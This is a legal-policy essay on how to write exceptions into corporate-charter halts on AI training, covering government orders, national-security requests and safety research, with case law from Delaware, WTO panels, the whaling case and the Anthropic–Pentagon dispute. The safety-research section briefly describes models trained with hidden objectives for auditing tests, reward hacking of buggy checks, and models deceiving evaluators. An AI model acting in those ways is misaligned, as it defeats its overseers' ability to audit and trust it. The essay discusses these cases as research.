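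Vulcan got the injunction partly because the agreements stated that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach. The Supreme Court held that this statement was enough to establish irreparable harm, which a court normally requires before granting an injunction. It also upheld Strine's finding that Vulcan had lost bargaining power. A charter could contain a similar statement about forbidden training, where the harm would be even harder to measure in money.

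Vulcan needed more than the words "legally required" to win, however. Potter Anderson's *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co* explains that Strine found the text could support either side's reading and relied on the negotiations to choose between them. Nye would never have signed an agreement that let Vulcan use the talks to launch a hostile bid against him.

A public company's charter may have no comparable drafting history. Most stockholders buy their shares later and never see the drafts, so a court may be reluctant to rely on those drafts. A drafter who wants Strine's result should write that the exception applies only to an external demand the company did not invite.

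The ruling is better support than *ThoughtWorks* for disregarding a supply contract that commits a developer to train. On Strine's reading, such a contract should not make the training "legally required", because the company chose to sign it. Another objection applies even if the company signed before anyone expected a halt. The usual remedy for breaking a contract is money, so the customer could probably make the company pay but not make it train.

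A directive that the developer asked for is a harder case. Like a subpoena, it comes from outside the company, and the agency may have its own good reasons for issuing it. Strine did not need to decide what happens when a company persuades an official to make the demand.

### The prevention doctrine

The prevention doctrine, another rule of contract law, may apply to a solicited directive. Under this doctrine, a party may not rely on a condition's failure if its own breach contributed materially to that failure. For example, a homeowner who has promised to pay a builder once an inspector approves the work cannot lock the inspector out and then refuse to pay.

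McCormick, then a vice chancellor, applied the doctrine in *Snow Phipps Group, LLC v. KCake Acquisition, Inc.* (2021). The private equity firm Kohlberg had agreed to buy DecoPac, which sells cake decorations, for $550 million. It had to complete the purchase only if its loans came through. After the pandemic began, Kohlberg failed to make the efforts it had promised to secure the loans, and they did not come through. McCormick held that Kohlberg could not use the missing loans as an excuse, and ordered it to buy the company.

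Kohlberg helped to prevent an event, whereas a developer under a training halt would be trying to cause one, a directive that permits training. The principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong covers both situations, but a court would have to extend the doctrine a little.

The need for a breach is a bigger obstacle. Kohlberg had promised to pursue the loans, but a developer that asks an agency for a directive may have broken no promise. Companies also have a constitutional right to petition the government. A stockholder would have to persuade the court that the halt clause includes an unwritten duty not to seek the halt's removal. The implied covenant of good faith might create that duty, but Delaware judges apply it sparingly.

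The outcome would probably depend on the company's role in producing the directive. If the company wrote the directive itself and found an official to sign it, a court could well refuse to let the company rely on it. If an agency asked how a halt would affect hospitals, and the company answered honestly, the directive would look like the agency's own decision. Most real cases would fall between these, and a stockholder would have the same trouble getting the evidence in time as the *Boardwalk* investors did.

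A company can even help write a binding order, because regulators often end investigations with consent orders whose terms the company negotiates and accepts. For example, a company under investigation for a model's privacy failures could propose a settlement that requires it to train a replacement. Once the regulator issues the order, the requirement to train is final, written and binding, and the first draft exception for government demands (from the discussion of the six parts of an exception) would allow the training run.

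The exception should therefore exclude any order that the company requested, encouraged or agreed to. A company might then have to fight a reasonable settlement to keep the exception. The drafter could instead allow consent orders only if an outside monitor confirms that the regulator would not accept any remedy that avoids training.

### Whether any current US instrument requires training

The most prominent federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee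 to oversee the work.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. With so little force, the accord would not be a "statute" or an "order", and probably not a "directive" either. Even on the UK Supreme Court's generous test, an instruction has to tell people that they must comply, but the accord records what the companies agreed to do.

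On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They must also announce by then how they will implement the technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

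A company can meet every deadline in the accord without training anything, although the fixed dates make the accord look more like a set of orders. The best argument that the accord calls for training rests on the promise to remedy problems that the internal team and the auditors find. A developer could say that its auditor had found a dangerous flaw and that retraining was the remedy. If the exception covers only training "required by law", this argument fails because the accord is voluntary and the company could withdraw the model instead. If the exception covers training "consistent with" a government commitment, the argument probably succeeds.

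The accord's political message would also help the company justify continued training. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If the charter made an exception for "national AI policy," a board that wanted to invoke it would have plenty to quote from that day alone.

An exception that mentions "executive orders" should cover only orders that legally bind the company and require the training run in question. Looser wording could cover Executive Order 14409, issued in June, which does neither. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. That instruction was to officials,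 and giving access to a finished model does not require any training.

Several bills in Congress would create legal duties, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A Senate draft reported in September would also let the government block models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

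The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a halt because it could slow training directly. A federal body called CAISI could require developers to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act passed, though most other measures would take 18 months to start. The emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill's sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

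Orders of this kind would be binding and would count as directives on any definition. But they would require a company to stop or slow down, so the company could obey both them and its charter. A company does not have to reach a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. If the government's halt ended before the charter's, the company would have to wait longer than the law required.

A poorly worded exception could turn these restrictions into permissions. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. If the charter exempts training "permitted by" or "in compliance with" federal law, a developer could treat an approval, or even the absence of a ban, as lifting its own halt. Limiting the exception to training "required by" federal law avoids this problem.

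Safety standards raise a similar difficulty. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, including before a company used them internally. A developer with an unfinished model could decide to release it, find that it fell short of the standard, and claim that the law now required more training. Martin Marietta made the same kind of argument about its exchange offer. But the law would require the model to meet the standard only if the company deployed it, and the company could choose not to deploy it during a halt.

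None of these instruments compels a company to train, so an exception limited to binding legal requirements would not release any company from a halt today. Pressure to train is more likely to come from defence and intelligence agencies. They could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work, or make informal requests that a company finds hard to refuse.

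## Exceptions for national-security requests

A government may need an AI capability sooner than a company can change its charter. Suppose a training halt has been in force for two months when a foreign state breaks into the control systems of American power stations. The Defense Department asks the developer to train a model on the intruders' code to find the same code elsewhere. Without an exception, the company needs Release or a charter amendment before it can help. An amendment requires a stockholder vote, and a public company has to tell its stockholders what they are voting on and why, which it cannot do if the attack is classified. A national-security exception would let the company help at once and keep the reason secret.

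A US federal appeals court took this kind of argument seriously in September 2026, when it ruled for the Pentagon in a dispute with Anthropic. The majority opinion mentioned the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A training halt does not shut down models already in use, but the military would have to rely on them as they age.

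An agency that wants a company to train a model during a halt usually has other options. It can use an existing model, go to another developer or issue a binding order, which an exception for legal requirements would already cover. An exception for requests therefore matters only when officials want the training but have not ordered it. They may have a good reason not to issue an order, since a phone call is quicker. But a company can get a call much more easily than an order, and a call leaves a court very little to examine.

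Secrecy makes the problem worse because a stockholder who suspects that a request was a pretext may be unable to find out who made it, or whether anyone did. The government can also keep evidence out of a private lawsuit by claiming the state secrets privilege. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, and the builders argued that the government had withheld technology they needed. The Supreme Court held that no court could decide this without exposing secrets, so it left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began. The same approach to a training halt would favour the company if it had already trained the model.

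### Eastern Air Lines and informal military pressure

In the 1960s Douglas Aircraft agreed to build nearly 100 jets for Eastern Air Lines for about half a billion dollars. It delivered 90 of them late, by a combined 7,426 days. Eastern sued Douglas, which had by then merged into McDonnell Douglas. The company blamed the delays on the Vietnam War, but a jury awarded Eastern about $24.6 million.

The contracts excused delays that were beyond the seller's control and not its fault. The listed causes included "any act of government, governmental priorities, allocation regulations or orders affecting materials". The military had slowed Douglas's suppliers, but mostly did so without issuing orders. Airliners had the same general priority rating as military aircraft under the Defense Production Act of 1950. In late 1965 the Defense Department tried to remove the airliners' rating. The industry objected,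 and the department dropped the plan in return for an informal understanding that particular military orders would come first.

Officials told individual firms that any firm that resisted would receive a formal directive. Pratt & Whitney, Douglas's only engine supplier, gave in to keep the rating on its commercial orders.

The trial judge told the jury that only formal ratings and directives counted, and the jury excused none of the 7,426 days of delay. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (Ainsworth, 1976). Earlier courts had looked at "the reality of coercion" rather than the form of the government's demand. Resistance would also have been futile, because the officials who made the informal requests could have issued binding orders instead. The policy of informal requests was therefore an act of government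 under the contracts, and a new jury would have to decide how much of the delay it had caused.

If a training halt had an exception for a run "resulting from any act of government", a court that followed Ainsworth might count a phone call from a general as such an act. In Delaware, the ruling would be only persuasive authority, since it applied California law to sales contracts. The companies in that case also had different incentives from an AI developer's. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first would have been in his company's economic interest. When a supplier gives up business to satisfy an official, its compliance suggests coercion. A developer under a halt probably wants to train, so its compliance with a request to do so is much weaker evidence.

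The aviation industry had also helped negotiate the policy that later excused Douglas. A drafter who wants to exclude requests the company encouraged, the problem raised by *Martin Marietta*, should therefore exclude them expressly.

### Whether the Defense Production Act reaches training

Ainsworth relied on the fact that the government could have compelled what it requested. The comparable question for a training halt is whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel a training run.

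The Act lets the President require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before its other work. Officials do this by giving a contract a priority rating. Contracts rated "DX" go ahead of those rated "DO", and both go ahead of unrated work. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime.

An order for priority access to an existing model fits most easily within the Act. An order to train a new model is harder to fit, and no court is known to have ruled on one. The Act covers services as well as goods, so it would probably apply to a developer that already fine-tunes models for paying customers. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, so a developer might be able to reject a training order if it has never trained a frontier model to a customer's specification.

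A company under a halt could also argue that it performs no training at all until Release. The government would reply that a company cannot use its charter to opt out of a federal statute. This seems the better argument if the company trained models for customers before the halt.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order relied on the Act's power to collect information, so it is weak evidence that the Act lets the government compel training.

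Section 707 of the Act also says that nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Ainsworth held that informal requests counted as orders under this section too. On that reading, a developer that trained under pressure from an agency could avoid damages even if its charter had no national-security exception.

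The shield probably matters less for a training halt than it did for late aircraft, because a stockholder enforcing a halt mostly wants a court to stop the run, and the shield does not mention injunctions. A formal order that validly required the run would still defeat the stockholder. The outcome is less clear if the charter lets an outside body appoint extra directors after a forbidden run, since the company might argue that losing control of its board is a "penalty".

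### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic. The company had supplied models to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

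Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government and defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this account as undisputed.

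Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. Neither designation relied on the Defense Production Act.

The department later claimed narrower powers than Hegseth had in his announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Anthropic's model, Claude, for work unrelated to the military.

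Courts have since reached opposite results on the two designations:

- **Section 3252 of the military procurement code.** This statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit the definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing the administration. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and the department's negotiator wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.
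- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.** On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld this designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the definition to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

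On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The 2018 Act designation remains in force. The Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

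The department wanted a contract term and never asked for a training run, so the dispute is better evidence of how officials apply pressure than of whether they can compel training. However, a demand about a model's behaviour could easily become a demand for training. The Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it.

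### Where a request becomes an order

Hegseth's demand came with a deadline and two threats, but Anthropic could legally refuse it. That makes it a request rather than an order, if an order is something a company may not lawfully refuse. No court has held that Anthropic had to accept the term, and the D.C. Circuit held only that the department could exclude a supplier that refused.

Under Ainsworth's approach, the demand looks more like an act of government, because an official with at least an arguable power to compel Anthropic had threatened to use it. A different board that wanted to comply could have cited the same meeting as proof that it had no choice. A charter exception that depends on pressure would therefore let the directors decide how much pressure was too much, while one that requires a legal duty to train would set a much clearer test.

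A strict test could cost the company a great deal, though. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reports. Officials might not be more forgiving if a company's charter left it no choice, because the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the 2018 Act's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic pointed out that it could not switch off a deployed model, the majority answered that the department would need new versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. Declining to train a model is not obviously the same as manipulating one, so the case against a company under a halt would be weaker. Directors might still want an exception to avoid the risk.

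The litigation also shows how reluctant judges are to interfere. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. It called the question of what counts as an urgent national-security interest one of several "novel and difficult questions". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI procurement "during an active military conflict".

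A Delaware judge deciding whether to halt a training run that the military wanted would face a similar choice, probably with less evidence. Even Anthropic did not see the documents supporting the section 3252 designation until after it sued.

### Self-judging clauses and the WTO

A charter might allow a training run that "the Secretary of Defense considers necessary for national security". The company would argue that the Secretary's view settles the matter. For decades, governments have made the same argument about self-judging clauses in treaties.

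In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice interpreted a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect a state's essential security interests. The court held that it could decide whether the measures were necessary. It contrasted the treaty's wording with that of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which permits action that a state "considers necessary" to protect those interests.

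A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on the self-judging version in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted road and rail freight from Ukraine crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. It claimed the security exception and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The agreement covers any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations".

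The panel held that "which it considers" allowed Russia to judge whether the restrictions were necessary, but not whether an emergency existed. The panel decided that itself and found that there was one, because of the conflict that had begun in 2014. It also required Russia to identify its security interests in good faith, and checked that the restrictions were at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia won the case because it met all of these requirements.

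Other governments did worse under the same approach. In 2020 a panel accepted Saudi Arabia's security reasons for measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not for its failure to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's programmes, because that failure had no plausible connection to security.

In 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and against an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese. They found no emergency in international relations serious enough to justify either measure. The United States maintains that WTO panels may not review national-security decisions. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings never became binding.

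The United States lost those cases on facts the panels could check, not on its belief that the measures were necessary. A drafter can therefore make a self-judging exception easier to review by adding a factual condition. If the exception covers "a run that the Secretary considers necessary to repel an armed attack on the United States," a court can check whether there was an attack. If the wording is only "necessary for national security," the court can review little except whether the Secretary was honest.

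The panel's plausibility test also resembles the one in *DV Realty*, where a decision stood unless it was so extreme that only bad faith could explain it. But an American judge may well defer more to an American defence secretary than a WTO panel would.

The halt clause is much weaker if its exception covers a run that "the Board considers necessary for national security". Directors of an AI company may have no military expertise or access to intelligence, but many would probably still honestly believe that the country needs their next model.

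### The 2008 immunity for telecom companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American telecom companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without court orders. Newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits. Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which let the Attorney General end such a lawsuit by giving the court a certificate.

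The certificate could state, among other grounds, that the company had acted on a written request from the Attorney General, the head of an intelligence agency or one of their deputies, indicating that the activity had been authorized by the President and determined to be lawful. This ground covered only activities that the President authorized between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. The judge had to accept the certificate if substantial evidence supported it, and could examine classified evidence in private. A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011.

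An exception to a training halt could borrow the requirement for a written request from a senior official. The letters to the telecom companies left a record that the Senate Intelligence Committee could check, which phone calls would not have done. The committee reported in 2007 that every letter mentioned the President's authorization and that all but one stated that the Attorney General had found the activities lawful. The remaining letter, which covered less than sixty days, cited the President's counsel instead. The record therefore identified a period when the Attorney General had not vouched for the surveillance, though it did not establish whether the surveillance was lawful.

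Because of the certificate, the customers could not litigate the merits of their claims. The court had to decide only whether the companies had received the right kind of assurance, not whether it was correct. Congress granted the immunity years after the companies had acted. Although a charter cannot make the Attorney General certify anything, it can bar training until an official has signed a certification.

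### Three wordings for the specimen clause

Suppose a company halts training because an evaluator reports that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Six weeks later, a Pentagon official phones the chief executive and asks the company, which had already been planning a stronger model, to provide one to defend military networks.

| Exception for a run... | What a court could check | Effect of the phone call |
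|---|---|---|
| "at the request of a national-security agency" | Whether someone at the agency asked for it | The company may train, with no end date |
| "as ordered under section 101 of the Defense Production Act" | Whether there is an order, and whether it covers this run | Probably no training, though the company could cite Ainsworth |
| "as certified in writing by the Secretary of Defense, for no more than 90 days" | The signature, the date and the run described | No training until the Secretary signs |

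The "request" wording offers almost no protection. It does not specify how senior the official must be, whether the request must be in writing or whether the agency must need the model. A company could offer to train a better model and suggest that an agency request it, and the agency would rarely have a reason to refuse.

The "ordered" wording is the strictest, but it must do more than cite the Act. Ainsworth treated informal requests as orders under the Act, so a company could claim that the phone call was one. The exception should therefore require a written, priority-rated order that the company may not lawfully refuse. Congress must also periodically renew the Act's main powers, and the exception would have no effect if they lapsed. The greater objection is that officials may never issue an order. In Anthropic's case, they threatened one and then used procurement penalties. A company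 with this exception would have to accept such penalties or amend its charter.

The "certified" wording is looser because it allows training that no law requires, but it requires a senior official to take responsibility for a particular run. The 2014 US pause on funding for certain virus research similarly left its national-security exception to the head of the funding agency. A Secretary of Defense may be willing to sign whatever a favoured contractor sends, but the certification would still be in the Secretary's name.

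The certificate could still be classified if a monitor with a security clearance received a copy. The company would tell stockholders only who had signed it and when it would expire. A drafter has to arrange the clearance before a halt begins, because getting one can take many months.

The 90-day limit is easy to get around if the official can renew the certificate indefinitely. The telecom companies received new letters at regular intervals for years. A charter could allow one renewal and require Release after that.

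A defence secretary can judge whether the military needs a model, but may know little about the danger that caused the halt. The certificate should state that the secretary has read the evaluator's report and that no existing model would meet the need. The evaluator could also set conditions for the training run, such as isolating the computers that hold the new model's weights.

The exception also has to limit the new model to the certified purpose. The specimen clause forbids training models but not selling those already trained, so without this limit the company could train a model for the Pentagon in 90 days and then offer it to everyone else.

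## Exceptions for safety research

A training halt is meant to give a company time to make its models safer, and some of that work requires training. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded. Experiments like this test whether auditors would catch a deceptive model, and they require training one first.

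A halt with no research exception could also be impossible to end. Suppose a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and Release requires an evaluator's report that the company has fixed the problem. If the fix is to retrain the model, and the halt covers retraining, the company cannot qualify for Release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists what he would use the time for, including much better interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), stronger control mechanisms and automating alignment research.

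Much safety research doesn't require training a large new model. Researchers can study the weights of existing models, write monitoring software or test safeguards on small models. But a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers will sometimes have a good reason to request a large training run. The drafter needs to write an exception that permits such a run without also allowing the company to train its next product.

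### Why safety training also improves capability

A company can honestly describe a training run as safety research and still end up with a more capable model. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of models' answers to train the models to follow instructions, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. The training also made a model with 1.3 billion parameters a better product, and raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

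Anthropic's recent plans contain a similar overlap. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, says the company is cleaning its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. If the automatic check on a programming task has a bug, the model can learn to exploit the bug instead of writing a working program. Fixing the check removes the reward for cheating, but it probably also makes the model a better programmer. A judge reviewing the next training run would struggle to tell which result the company wanted, and its engineers might disagree.

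Safety and capabilities research probably overlap most in automated alignment research. A model that can plan and run experiments on making AI honest could probably do the same for experiments on training AI more cheaply. Anthropic has tried to separate the two by restricting how it uses a new model. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of its capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. That rule depends on what each experiment is for, and Anthropic's own staff would ordinarily decide that.

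The same people can also do both safety and capabilities work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security projects. When a halt ends, they will still know whatever they learned about training during it.

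### The research that continued during Anthropic's 2026 delay

Those transfers were part of a wider slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

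Anthropic's delay did not cover smaller-scale research and development. A footnote to the essay, quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), says that continuing this work "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". The footnote covers internal research of every kind, so it does not isolate how much safety research adds to capability. It does suggest that a halt on only the largest runs lets a good deal of progress continue.

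In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In the same model, the 14-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. Both estimates have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Even if the first postponement were several times longer, it would still be less than half of the six weeks.

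Anthropic's delay was voluntary, and the company can end it at any time, so it offers little evidence of how a court would read an exception. It is more useful for showing why a charter's definitions matter. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and computing power on post-training, the later stages that shape a model's skills and behaviour. The announcement does not settle this. A charter that halted only "pretraining" would allow the company to do this without a research exception.

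### Whaling in the Antarctic

The International Court of Justice has ruled on a research exception to a moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, adopted the moratorium in 1982, setting catch limits at zero. Article VIII of the convention still let a government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions the government "thinks fit". Permit holders could sell the meat.

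Japan's objection to the moratorium would have exempted it, but it withdrew the objection in 1986. The following season it began a research programme in the Antarctic under Article VIII, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005, before the commission's scientific committee had finished reviewing that programme, Japan started a second one, JARPA II, with no end date and roughly double the minke target.

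| Species | Yearly target under JARPA II | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in each of the next several seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Australia sued Japan in 2010. Japan replied that Article VIII whaling fell wholly outside the convention and that the court had no power to judge the character of permits Japan had granted, as ASIL's *Australia v. Japan* explains. The International Court of Justice rejected this in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Article VIII let Japan decide whether to grant a permit and on what conditions, but whether the killing was for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The words "thinks fit" applied to the conditions of a permit and did not let Japan decide what counted as research.

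The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It declined to define scientific research and rejected a four-part definition that Australia had taken largely from one of its expert witnesses. It also did not judge whether Japan's objectives were worth pursuing. Officials could have other motives, such as keeping a whaling fleet employed, as long as the research objectives alone justified the number of whales killed. Japan could use meat sales to pay for the research but could not kill extra whales to raise money.

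JARPA II broadly counted as scientific research, but its design did not fit its aims. The court gave several reasons:

- The two programmes had similar objectives, and Japan could not explain why the second needed so many more whales.
- The fin and humpback targets were too small to produce the information Japan wanted, by its own calculations.
- Japan had not studied whether it could replace some of the killing with methods such as biopsies and satellite tags.
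- The catches fell far below the targets, yet Japan never revised the targets or the objectives. It also said that it could get meaningful results from the smaller catches, which made the targets look excessive.
- After about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither concerned the programme's objectives.

The court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the programme's permits and grant no more. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the rules on submitting its plans for scientific review. A company could likewise send every research proposal to a monitor, as its charter required, and still be training for a purpose the exception does not cover.

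Japan said it would comply, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014), and it killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It continued to hunt in the North Pacific under a separate research programme. In October 2015 it stopped letting other states bring disputes about living marine resources against it at the court. That December its ships returned to the Antarctic under a new research plan, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. The judges had refused Australia's request for an order against all future permits that were not for research, because the convention already barred such permits. Japan left the commission in 2019, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

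The court's test would work well for a training halt. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps) to find out whether larger models are better at deceiving their evaluators. A judge could ask why the company chose that size, whether it tried a smaller model first, and what it would do differently depending on the result. If the run were also the size of the company's planned product, the company would need to explain the match. The judge would not need to decide whether the research question is interesting.

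Whether a Delaware judge would apply such a test depends mostly on the exception's wording. "A run for purposes of safety research" would allow it, but "a run that the Board determines in good faith to be safety research" would probably limit the judge to deciding whether the directors were honest, as in *DV Realty*. A lawsuit may also be too slow to help. The whaling case took nearly four years, and Japan kept hunting throughout.

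### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial experiments in virology make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that could reasonably be expected to have either effect on influenza viruses or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases.

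The head of the agency funding a project could exempt it from the funding pause by determining that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to the National Institutes of Health's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Officials made these decisions one project at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

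The pause stopped 21 projects, according to the count reported when it ended in December 2017. NIH had let ten of them resume by then. Some of the exempted scientists were adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so they could test vaccines and drugs on the animals.

"Urgently necessary" is stricter than most wording a company would choose for itself, yet nearly half the projects met it. The officials may have been too generous, since the head of an agency that chose to fund a project has some reason to want it finished. Or the pause may at first have covered useful work that posed little danger. The MERS exemptions fit the second explanation better, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which is right. Either way, strict wording does not guarantee few exemptions, especially when the person who decides wants the research done.

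The pause's scope may be a better model than its exception. NIH's notice did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless scientists could reasonably expect the tests to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. That boundary depends on an experiment's likely result, whatever the scientist's purpose. A training halt could likewise deny the exception to any run that the company could reasonably expect to produce a model that scores higher than its existing ones on named tests. This condition would rule out some useful safety research, but it would also prevent the company from qualifying for the exception on good intentions alone.

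Federal policy has since become stricter. *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), issued in July by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says that dangerous gain-of-function research "should not be supported domestically or internationally".

A charter halt forbids training regardless of who funds it. This is an important difference from the 2014 pause, which only withheld public money, so a privately funded laboratory could continue, although the government encouraged it to stop.

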